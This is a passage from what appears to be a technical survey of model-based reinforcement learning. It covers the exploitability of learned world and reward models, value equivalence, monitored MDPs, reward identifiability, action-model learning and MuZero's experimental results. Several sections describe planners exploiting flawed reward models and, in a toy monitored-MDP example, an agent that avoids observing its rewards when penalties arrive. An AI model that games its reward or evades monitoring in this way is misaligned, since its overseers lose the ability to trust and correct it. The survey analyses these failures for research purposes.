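Learned reward models have the same weakness, and the usual checks may not reveal it. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), planners searched for actions that a reward model trained on preference labels would score highly. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task but one. One reward model, for a drawer task, had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its ranking of the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Another scored 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals.

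*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a model can avoid such mistakes. It calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the environment. If policies may depend on the time step, every imperfect model is exploitable, except for models that still rank all policies correctly and trivial cases where all policies have the same value. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that the model is unexploitable. An exploitable model may still do little harm, since a reversal between two policies of nearly equal value loses almost no reward, and the theorem doesn't show that a planner will find the reversals that lose more.

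The paper uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a planning horizon that is safe if small reversals are tolerated. The horizon strongly affects the bound. For $\epsilon_T = 0.01$ and perfect rewards, the bound is 33% of the largest possible value at a discount of 0.99, but only about 4% at 0.9.

A planner with a poor model can therefore do better by using a shorter horizon than its task requires. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) builds on a 2015 bound of this kind. In small random environments, intermediate discount factors worked best for planning, and the best one rose as the model had more data. A lower discount factor also leaves fewer policies that could appear optimal, so the planner is less likely to pick one that is overrated. But it makes the planner ignore rewards beyond its horizon, so it doesn't help in a game that gives a reward only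 at the end.

### Models that are only right about value

The simulation lemma asks for accurate next states, but MuZero's hidden states needn't correspond to real positions at all. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard that fits such models better. It uses the Bellman operator, which takes one step with policy $\pi$, collects the reward and scores the next state with some function $v$:

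$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy picks and $S'$ is the next state. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if the model's version of this operator gives the same result as the environment's for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$.

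Suppose that a move in a dice game leads with equal probability to a position that $v$ scores as 0 or one that it scores as 10. A model in which the move always leads to a position scored as 5 gives the correct expected value for this $v$, but would usually give the wrong one for a different $v$. Adding policies and functions to the sets rules out more wrong models, until only the true one remains. In an environment with 50 states, 4 actions and known rewards, four policies that each always take a different action and 50 linearly independent functions are enough to identify the true model.

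Of those functions, a planner needs only the value functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Even when the set contains every policy, many wrong models meet this definition. They can be wrong about scenery that never affects reward, for example. In one gridworld, a model with diagonal moves that the real grid forbids still gave every policy the correct value.

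A model is accurate enough for planning if it gets the value of every deterministic policy right. Grimm and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment. But an environment with 50 states and 4 actions has $4^{50}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{30}$, and an agent will only ever try a few of them.

Leaving out even one policy can break the guarantee. In Sutton's maze, after the shortcut opens, a model could be exactly right about every policy that takes the long way round and still predict a wall where the shortcut is. If the policy through the shortcut is the only optimal one, planning in this model will miss it. Jinke He and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in trained MuZero agents, whose value predictions got worse for policies further from the one that collected the data.

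In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues also connect this theory to MuZero. They show that the squared error in proper value equivalence is at most a constant times MuZero's average loss, so reducing the loss lowers the upper limit on that error. The proof uses a simplified loss, with squared errors in reward and value and no policy term. It also assumes that the search's value estimates equal the network's and that the largest value error is at most a fixed multiple of the average one.

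The result holds only for the policy that MuZero is currently following. It gives a reason to trust the model's value for that policy in the states the policy reaches, but not the model's value for a better policy, which the search is meant to find. The loss also can't reach zero in an environment with randomness, because actual rewards and results vary around their averages.

Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the set by also training the model on the value functions of stored past policies. This gave a small but significant improvement on 57 Atari games. The set still covers only policies the agent has already had.

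### A bias when the environment is random

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that chance can make a loss of this kind lower for a wrong model than for the correct one, however much data there is. They call such a loss *uncalibrated*.

In the dice game, suppose that the model is stochastic and perfect, so it samples the position worth 0 or the one worth 10 with equal probability. The real game does the same independently. Half the time the two results differ by 10, so the average squared error is 50. That error is only 25 for a model that always predicts a position worth 5, and 26 for one that always predicts 4. If the network can't represent the 5, minimizing this error in training will therefore produce a model with the wrong average instead of the perfect one.

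The extra penalty equals the variance of the model's value predictions. Voelcker and colleagues remove it by estimating that variance from several model samples and subtracting the estimate. This works because an agent can draw any number of samples from its model for the same situation, whereas the real environment usually gives only one result.

A second bias, in the value function itself, is harder to remove. Half the time that the perfect model samples the position worth 10, the real game has gone to the position worth 0, and training pulls the estimate for the first towards the result of the second. Both estimates drift towards 5, so a search can no longer use them to distinguish the two positions. Subtracting the variance corrects only the average, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function separately, with an ordinary loss that starts from real states.

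The original MuZero has neither bias because its dynamics function is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic model in hidden states predicts the expected value one step ahead exactly, even in a random environment. However, training may not find that model, and a loss like EfficientZero's, which pulls the predicted hidden state towards the next real one, can make it harder to find. If the loss uses squared distance, it pulls the prediction towards the average of the possible next hidden states, and the value of that average equals the average value only if value is a linear function of the hidden state (plus a constant).

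In tests on small random environments, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error except where the environment was nearly deterministic. Correcting the bias clearly improved a MuZero-style agent on simulated humanoid robots but made less difference on simulated dogs.

### Agents that can reach many goals must know the dynamics

An agent with one fixed reward can succeed with a model that is wrong about much of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve enough different goals must have a mostly accurate model, even if that model is implicit and the agent never plans.

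Their environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. It has no reward. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach the door, then press the button", and chooses actions. A goal's *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals it puts in sequence. The agent's *failure rate* $\delta$ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent: on every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Given such an agent, anyone who can query its policy can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

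$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to make the agent choose between two goals. Suppose a robot stands on an icy floor, and someone wants to know how often "step right" succeeds from a certain cell. The robot is told to return to that cell and try to step right 20 times. To meet its goal, it must succeed at most $k$ times if its first action is $a$, or more than $k$ times if its first action is $b$. The first action therefore shows which outcome is more likely according to the robot's policy.

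The questioner repeats this for each $k$ from 0 to 20. If the true probability is 0.35, the best choice switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" between $k=6$ and $k=7$, from which the questioner can infer that the probability is around a third. More repetitions give a finer estimate but require an agent that is competent at deeper goals. If an imperfect agent stays within its limit on failures, it can choose wrongly only when the two outcomes are about equally likely, so the questioner can still locate the switching point approximately.

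For $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. For a rare event with $P = 0.01$, the limit at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be good at long tasks without having learned that a rare accident can happen. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent whose goals involve only the next state needn't encode any dynamics, since nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its choices.

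They tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

This fits with the work on value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2020 that requiring value equivalence for more policies and functions eventually rules out every model except the true one. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a large variety of goals has a similar effect. MuZero learns one reward per game, so its model need not be accurate about parts of the game that are irrelevant to that reward. An agent for open-ended tasks can't rely on such a limited model, and it can't be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in a domain whose dynamics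 it can't learn. However, the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains information about the dynamics, not that the agent uses it to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may now choose actions at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. If a rate of one half were allowed, the agent could decide every bet by coin toss, and its choices would reveal nothing. The agent may also see only part of the state.

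The extension to partial observation still defines goals in terms of the true states, which makes it weaker than it sounds. An agent could achieve such a goal without being able to observe that it had. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the dynamics.

For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also simplifies the bets to a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If an action succeeds 20% of the time, for example, seven failures in a row are slightly more likely than one success (0.21 against 0.20), but eight are less likely (0.17). A perfect agent's choices in these two bets show that the action's success probability is between 0.188 and 0.204. With bets like this, the error shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem.

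All these theorems assume that the agent is given its goal in a formal language that specifies the goal states, and that the set of actions is fixed in advance. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues compare both with their theorem, which derives the model from a policy and its goals. The theorem therefore establishes that the agent knows the dynamics, but it does not cover inferring reward, where several rewards can explain the same experience equally well.

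## Theory: when reward and legal actions can be inferred from experience

Whether an agent can infer its environment's reward depends on the kind of data it gets as well as the amount. The agent may observe the reward at every step or only at some steps. It may observe no reward but get responses from the environment that hint at one. Or it may observe only another agent's behaviour. A reward is *identifiable* from one kind of data if, given enough of that data, no other reward fits.

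### When every step shows its reward

An agent that sees every reward can still learn a reward model that is correct for every transition in its records but wrong for other transitions.

Suppose a machine has a button with a lamp in it. An agent has pressed the button 50 times and received +1 each time, and the lamp happened to be lit for every press. The rules "pressing gives +1" and "pressing gives +1 only while the lamp is lit" both predict all 50 rewards. The agent can find out which rule is wrong by pressing once with the lamp off, since both rules predict the same reward whenever it is lit.

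The number of rules that fit the agent's experience can grow quickly with the number of features in the scene. If ten features were present at every success, the reward might require any combination of them, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidate rules. An agent that can remove one feature at a time needs only ten tests to find the true rule, provided that the rule is a plain list of required features. Some agents that write their model as a program deliberately look for such tests, but an agent that can only watch may never get the data it needs.

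### When only some steps show their reward

A household robot that learns from its owner's feedback gets none if it spills water while the owner is out, although the spill is just as unwelcome. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models such situations by adding a second process, the *monitor*. The environment produces a reward $r^e$ at every step, and the monitor shows the agent either this reward or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "not observed". The monitor has its own state, such as whether the owner is home. The agent may be able to change that state, for instance by pressing a button, and may receive a separate reward $r^m$ for doing so, which is often negative. The agent's task is to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e + r^m$, including any $r^e$ it doesn't observe.

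Treating $\bot$ as zero is the obvious shortcut, but it can make an agent look at its rewards too rarely or too often. In a three-state example from Parisi and colleagues, the best policy moves back and forth between states B and C for a total reward of 0. An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero moves between A and B instead and calculates a total of 2, because it avoids looking when the penalty arrives. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) reports the opposite problem. A simulated robot earned +1 for watering a dry plant and could ask to see its rewards, which subtracted 0.2 per step. The version that treated unseen rewards as zero never stopped asking, presumably because watering appeared worthless when the reward was hidden. Another version learned a reward model from the visible rewards and used it to predict the rest.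 It soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.

Parisi and colleagues show that an agent with such a reward model converges to an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to keep reaching every combination of environment and monitor state. Every environment reward must be visible in at least one monitor state. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning it either shows the real reward or hides it.

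If even one reward is never visible, the agent may be unable to learn the optimal policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims for the policy that does best if every permanently hidden reward has the lowest possible value. An agent choosing between a snake, some gold and a door whose outcome it can never observe should take the gold, even though the door may hide a bigger treasure.

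As in Sutton's maze, a pessimistic agent has no reason to go and look, so Kazemipour and colleagues alternate between two kinds of episode. In *optimize* episodes, the agent plans with the pessimistic model. In *observe* episodes, it ignores the task and tries to see rewards it has not seen yet. After $n$ failed attempts to see a reward from some state and action, it assumes that the chance of seeing it there is at most

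$$1 - e^{-c/n}$$

where the constant $c$ sets how sure it wants to be. With $c = 3$, the limit is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually stops trying.

They prove a limit on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best pessimistic one. The limit is polynomial in the size of the problem and proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time therefore makes the limit 20 times higher than one that always works. In tests on small grids, their agent beat an earlier algorithm on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. It also learned to avoid cells whose rewards were permanently hidden, while the earlier algorithm kept visiting them. That test was bound to favor pessimism, because each hidden reward was −10, the worst possible.

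These guarantees treat every state separately, as a table does. A neural network can do better by generalising, if the hidden part of the environment resembles the visible part. Mohammedalamen and Bowling showed their plant-watering robot its rewards only in the left half of a room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because the data cannot rule out that watering is bad in the right half. The robot still watered plants correctly in both halves. When they put cacti only in the right half, where the robot could not see the −1 penalty for watering one, it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants there.

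Training many reward models and planning for the most pessimistic of them reduced this kind of mistake. The researchers let the robot see rewards for plants and cacti on the left, then added unfamiliar plants on the right. The ordinary agent watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, with wide variation between runs. The cautious versions watered it about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants somewhat more often than before. But a cautious agent would also neglect an unfamiliar plant that needed water.

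### When the reward shows only in reactions

The user of a prosthetic arm doesn't give it a numerical reward, but sensors may pick up a brain signal that differs when the arm does the right thing. The arm's software has to learn which signal means approval. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, study when this is possible. In each round, the learner sees a situation $x$, picks an action $a$ and observes a feedback signal $y$, but not the reward $r$, which is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong.

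The learner chooses a policy $\pi$ and a *decoder* $\psi$, which turns feedback into a guess at the reward. Choosing both to maximise the decoded reward would fail, because a decoder that always outputs 1 would win. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the advantage over a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. Suppose that the feedback depends only on the hidden reward, and not on the situation or the action in any other way. Then this advantage equals

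$$\bigl(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\bigr)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\psi \mid r=1] - \mathbb{E}[\psi \mid r=0]\bigr)$$

where $V$ is a policy's true average reward. The second factor measures how well the decoder separates success from failure, and it is the same for every policy. A decoder that makes mistakes but gets the direction right therefore still ranks the policies that beat random play correctly.

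The product is also positive if both factors are negative. This happens when a learner mistakes approval for disapproval and acts as badly as it can. Suppose one of ten actions is right in each situation, so random play succeeds 10% of the time. The correct solution scores $(1 - 0.1) \times 1 = 0.9$ and the inverted one $(0 - 0.1) \times (-1) = 0.1$, so the learner picks the correct one. With two actions, both solutions score 0.5 and the learner can't tell which is correct. The method therefore relies on knowing that random actions usually fail.

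The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose the sensor picks up a motor vibration caused by action 3. A decoder that treats vibration as approval, combined with a policy that always takes action 3, also scores $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, so the learner could settle on this useless policy. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the assumption by allowing feedback to depend on the action as well as the reward, though still not on the situation. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, keep the original assumption and build it into training. They penalise decoders when the decoded reward does not fully explain the link between the feedback and the situation or action, which improved performance in their experiments.

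In the setting of Xie and colleagues, each round is a new situation that doesn't depend on earlier actions. Inferring the reward is harder for a planner, because an approving reaction may be a response to something it did twenty steps earlier.

### When the agent sees only someone else's behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from a demonstrator's behaviour, is difficult because very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for final states, and change the reward to

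$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is called *potential shaping*. Adding up the new rewards along a path cancels every $\Phi$ term except $-\Phi$ of the first state. That term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

In a corridor with a start, a middle cell and a goal, entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.9. Let $\Phi$ be 5 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then $4.5$ for entering the middle cell from the start, $-5$ for stepping back and $-4$ for entering the goal. Walking straight to the goal gives a return of $4.5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 0.9$, exactly as under the true reward, and is still the best plan. Yet someone who read the shaped reward literally would conclude that the demonstrator wants to reach the middle cell and avoid the goal.

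With 50 states and 4 actions, there are 200 rewards to find, but a demonstrator's policy has only 150 free numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 50 missing numbers correspond to one value of $\Phi$ per state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that economists make the answer unique by adding one restriction per state, such as fixing the reward of one action. The inferred rewards are then correct only if the restrictions are.

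*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what each kind of data leaves unknown about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. A perfect demonstrator reveals only which actions are best. If a demonstrator makes random mistakes in a known pattern, with worse mistakes less frequent, the frequencies also show how much better one action is than another. Human comparisons between short clips of behaviour can determine the reward of every possible transition, again provided that the mistakes follow a known pattern. In the paper's model, a person who prefers one clip 73% of the time values it 1 unit more than the other, and one who prefers it 88% of the time values it 2 units more. A person who never made mistakes would reveal only how the clips rank.

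Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent only needs a good policy for the environment where the demonstrations took place, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose that an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B have the same average as 5 for both, so the demonstrator would behave the same way under either. If A becomes 90% likely, the first average rises to 9 while the second stays at 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics have changed, the actions can be assigned any average rewards, and some reward function that fits the old data perfectly will produce them. This result assumes that the reward can depend on the next state, and it covers every reward function consistent with the data, including ones a sensible learner might not choose. Still, demonstrations in a simulator don't by themselves guarantee that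 the inferred reward will lead to good plans in the real world.

Watching demonstrators with the same reward in different conditions removes much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that demonstrations under two different discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the corridor, suppose a second demonstrator has a discount of 0.5 and can wait by pushing against a wall. Under the shaped reward above, entering the goal from the middle cell gives −4, while waiting there forever gives −0.5 per step, or a discounted total of −1, so this demonstrator would never enter the goal. Under the true reward, they would walk straight in, and seeing them do so rules out the shaped reward.

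Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. If it can set the dynamics freely, a small, logarithmic number of experiments recovers as much of the reward as behaviour can reveal. In practice, a learner often can't control the dynamics and may not know the demonstrators' discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested that case on a toy problem with two demonstrators. For every pair of discount factors tested, there was a reward that reproduced the observed behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

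A demonstrator may also have false beliefs about the environment. Someone who takes a long detour may like the view or may not know about the shortcut. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the demonstrator's whole world model, including its reward, as unknown and examines which future actions remain possible given the demonstrator's past actions.

### Preferences or mistakes?

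All these methods assume something about how well the demonstrator plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred about the reward without that assumption. They model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $p(R)$.

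Suppose somebody always takes the shortest way out of a maze. They may want to get out and plan well, want nothing and simply move that way, enjoy each step for its own sake without thinking ahead, or want to stay inside but always choose the worst action for that goal. All four descriptions predict the same behaviour. This ambiguity, unlike the one from reward shaping, may remain even when the observer watches the person in more environments, because assuming a strange enough planner can explain behaviour in any environment.

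Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the description. Any planner and reward together determine the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the policy. The "wants nothing" description is hardly longer than the policy, so it is among the simplest. The "wants the opposite" description is a reasonable explanation with two minus signs added, one to the reward and one to the planner, so it is barely more complex than the original. An agent that acted on it would do the opposite of what the person wants.

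A simple theorem shows that any reward can fit any behaviour. The claims about simplicity are less formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. The objection that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics doesn't rescue the inference of preferences. Physicists split their description of the world into laws and initial conditions, and someone could fold the initial conditions into the laws without making the description much longer, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can use either description, whereas an agent that wants to help somebody needs the reward itself.

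A more constructive reply is to add assumptions about people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers two: that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and that the observer already knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks. Under the second assumption, an observer could watch someone play games they are clearly trying to win, learn what mistakes they tend to make, and allow for those mistakes elsewhere. This reply is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that the observer needs an assumption that behaviour alone can't supply.

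### Learning which actions are legal

Legality is easier to learn than preferences, because the environment determines whether an action works. Researchers in automated planning usually describe an action by its *effects* and its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can happen. For example, opening a locked door might require holding the key and standing next to the door.

The basic method for learning an action's preconditions is to keep every fact that was true each time the action worked. If a robot has opened a door with the radio on and with it off, but always while holding the key, then holding the key may be a precondition and the state of the radio can't be. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (2024) applies this idea to records that contain only the sequence of actions and no description of the states, so its method constructs the relevant facts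 itself. If the records are complete enough, the preconditions it learns for an action include all the real ones.

Records can also leave out which objects an action affected. For example, "push right" in a box-pushing game doesn't name the box that moves. The algorithm in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) looks for a condition that picks out the missing object, such as "the box directly to the right of the player". It builds this condition one fact at a time and discards a version if the action worked in any state where no object satisfies that version.

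Juba, Le and Stern's *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) shows how comparing an action's successes can guarantee safety. The learner starts by requiring every fact that could be a precondition and drops one only when the action succeeds without it. A real precondition holds at every success, so the learner never drops it. Any action the learned model permits is therefore legal, and every plan made with it will work in the real environment. The guarantee assumes that the agent can observe the whole state and that actions have no random effects.

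The number of recorded trajectories it needs grows linearly with the potential size of the action model. A standard argument shows where this comes from, if only the preconditions are unknown. Suppose there are $k$ possible preconditions across all actions, each of which the model either requires or doesn't. That makes $2^k$ possible models. A model that wrongly forbids more than a share $\varepsilon$ of successful trajectories has at most a $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ chance of permitting $m$ random ones. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no such model survives

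$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(k \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

trajectories. For 100 possible preconditions and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, about 1,450 trajectories are enough, and for 200, about 2,830. New tasks must resemble the recorded ones for this to hold.

Safety makes the model overcautious. If the lights were on every time the robot opened the door, its model requires the lights to be on, so the robot will not open the door in the dark. The model also never permits an action that does not appear in the records. An agent that follows such a model never collects the evidence that would correct it.

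Rejected actions make up for this if a rejection does no harm. A rejection proves that at least one precondition is missing, but usually doesn't show which one. The robot can find out by changing one fact at a time. If it has the key, stands next to the door and tries with the lights off, success shows that the lights don't need to be on, and rejection shows that they do. If $k$ candidate preconditions remain, the robot needs at most $k$ such tests, provided that it can arrange them. A chess program connected to a server can test moves without harm, but a robot that tests whether a shelf will hold its weight could be damaged if the shelf breaks.

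All these methods assume that the agent at least knows which actions exist. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) considers an agent that must discover some of them by exploring. A later paper on the same framework, *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), shows that this agent can still learn to act almost optimally if and only if its chances of discovering a missing action on the first try, the second try and so on add up to infinity. If the chance on try $t$ falls as $1/t$, the sum is infinite and the agent can even learn in polynomial time, but if it falls as $1/t^2$, the sum is finite and the agent may never find an action it needs.

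### Optimism as an answer to missing data

An agent that explores has to assume something about actions it hasn't tried, and the standard choice is to assume they are excellent. *R-max*, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, starts with a model in which every action in every state leads to an imaginary state. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes this as a state where the agent would stay forever and collect the maximum reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1, the total discounted reward there is 20. Once the agent has tried an action often enough in some state, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the results it has recorded. It always follows the best plan in its current model.

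If this plan stays among well-known states, it is close to optimal, because the agent overestimates the alternatives and still prefers it. If the plan leads somewhere unknown, the agent learns something, which can happen only a limited number of times because there are only so many unknown actions. An R-max agent with the lit button from earlier would settle the question by pressing it with the lamp off as soon as it could.

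The limit is polynomial but very loose. The version of R-max in *MDPs with Unawareness* counts an action as known only after at least $(4|S|TR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ tries, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $T$ is roughly how many steps a policy needs to reach its average reward. With 50 states, $T = 10$, a maximum reward of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 8 trillion tries for each action in each state. In a deterministic maze, one try of each action in each state would be enough, but even that is too many in an environment like the plant-watering room, which has more than $10^{21}$ states.

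Optimism also fails when the agent can't see the reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth the maximum and takes the nearer one. Because it sees no reward, it has no reason to lower its estimate and keeps going back for the same coin. It never presses the button, because doing so brings a penalty and appears to gain nothing. The paper's alternative sends the agent to the state and action it has tried least, at a rate that declines over time, whether or not the agent expects more reward there.

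The most serious danger is damage that the agent can't undo. An optimistic agent treats an untested step over a ledge as its most promising action. The guarantee for R-max limits how many steps the agent spends acting badly, but not how much damage a single step can do. This hardly matters in a video game that restarts after every loss. A robot, however, needs to treat an untested action as unsafe if it could break something. Safe action-model learning makes this assumption, but it prevents the robot from discovering that a forbidden action was harmless. Neither default suits every action, so the agent or its designers have to know in advance which mistakes are reversible.

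The table lists the main cases, assuming unlimited data unless it states otherwise.

| What the agent observes | Conditions | What it can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step | It can try the relevant actions | Reward of every transition it has visited | Reward of unvisited transitions |
| Reward at some steps | Truthful monitor, every reward visible in some reachable situation | An optimal policy | Nothing needed for the task |
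| Some rewards never visible | Known lowest possible reward | The best policy for the worst case | The hidden rewards |
| Reactions to single actions | Reactions depend only on the hidden reward, random actions usually fail | A nearly optimal policy, with enough data | Which of several steps caused a reaction |
| One demonstrator in one environment | Known dynamics, discount and pattern of mistakes | A reward that explains the behaviour | Shaping, and the reward under new dynamics |
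| Demonstrators with different discounts or environments | Same reward, known and sufficiently different conditions | The reward up to a constant | The constant |
| A demonstrator of unknown rationality | None | The demonstrator's policy | The reward, including its sign |
| Successful actions only | Fully visible states, no randomness | A model that permits only legal actions | Legal actions unlike those in the records |
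| Accepted and rejected actions | As above, and the agent can safely change one fact at a time | The exact preconditions | Actions it doesn't know exist |

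## Experiments on games: how well MuZero plays and how accurate its model is

No theorem guarantees that a model trained like MuZero's will support good planning, so researchers have had to test whether it does. Tests in 2019 and 2020 mostly measured playing strength, and MuZero matched or beat the best programs of the time. Later studies examined the model itself and found it accurate mainly for the moves that MuZero would make anyway.

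### Playing strength

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on each game for a million training steps. In chess and shogi, it became as strong as AlphaZero, which used the true rules in its search. In Go, it played slightly better than AlphaZero, although its network did less computation for each position in the search tree. They suggest that each hidden state builds on the one before it, so the network can reuse earlier analysis instead of starting afresh at every node.

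Atari scores need a common scale, because one game pays out in single points and another in hundreds of thousands. The usual scale sets random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, random play earns 1.72 points, the human tester 30.47 and MuZero 864. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%, MuZero scores about 3,000%. After training on 20 billion frames per game, its median score over all 57 games was 2,041%. The best earlier agent, R2D2, had a median of 1,921% after nearly twice as many frames. R2D2 is *model-free*, meaning it learns values directly from experience and never predicts what its actions will lead to. MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

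The Reanalyze variant reached a median of 731% with only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. The best earlier agent with that much data had reached 431%.

Despite these medians, MuZero scored below the human testers in six games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the humans averaged 4,753 and R2D2 2,061, and 0.4 in Venture, where the humans averaged 1,188. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player earns the first points only after a long series of correct moves. Until MuZero happens to complete that series, it has almost nothing to learn from, because every reward it records is zero and it isn't trained to predict the screen.

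The Atari simulator is deterministic, so an agent might score well by memorising one long sequence of button presses. Schrittwieser and colleagues guarded against this by starting each test game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. In a second test, they started games from positions that human experts had reached. Most scores did not fall much, and Breakout went only from 864 to 850, but Q\*bert fell from 72,276 to 39,302 and Boxing from 100 to 57.

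### More search helps in Go but not much in Atari

An agent with a good model should play better when it searches longer. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this on trained agents. In Go, MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, and it kept getting stronger as the searches lengthened to 10 seconds. It also kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. This is the best evidence that MuZero's model of Go is good enough for serious planning.

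In Atari, the average score rose only until about 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training, and then levelled off and fell slightly. Even a single simulation, which means playing the move the policy network rates as most probable, gave good results. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari and that the policy network has already learned most of what search could add.

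Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small Pacman with computer-generated mazes (Minipacman), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three simulated bodies that the agent had to swing up, run with or keep standing. In every task except Go, they then varied how the trained agents searched. When they increased the search to 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below the standard agent's. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator more than doubled the score in Ms. Pacman, but the median gain across these tasks was only about 2 points. The Ms. Pacman result also overstates the simulator's advantage over the learned model, because the simulator contains information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

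So on most of these tasks, extra search adds little mainly because the policy network already plays about as well as the search can with the available value estimates, rather than because of model error.

### Planning mostly helps during training

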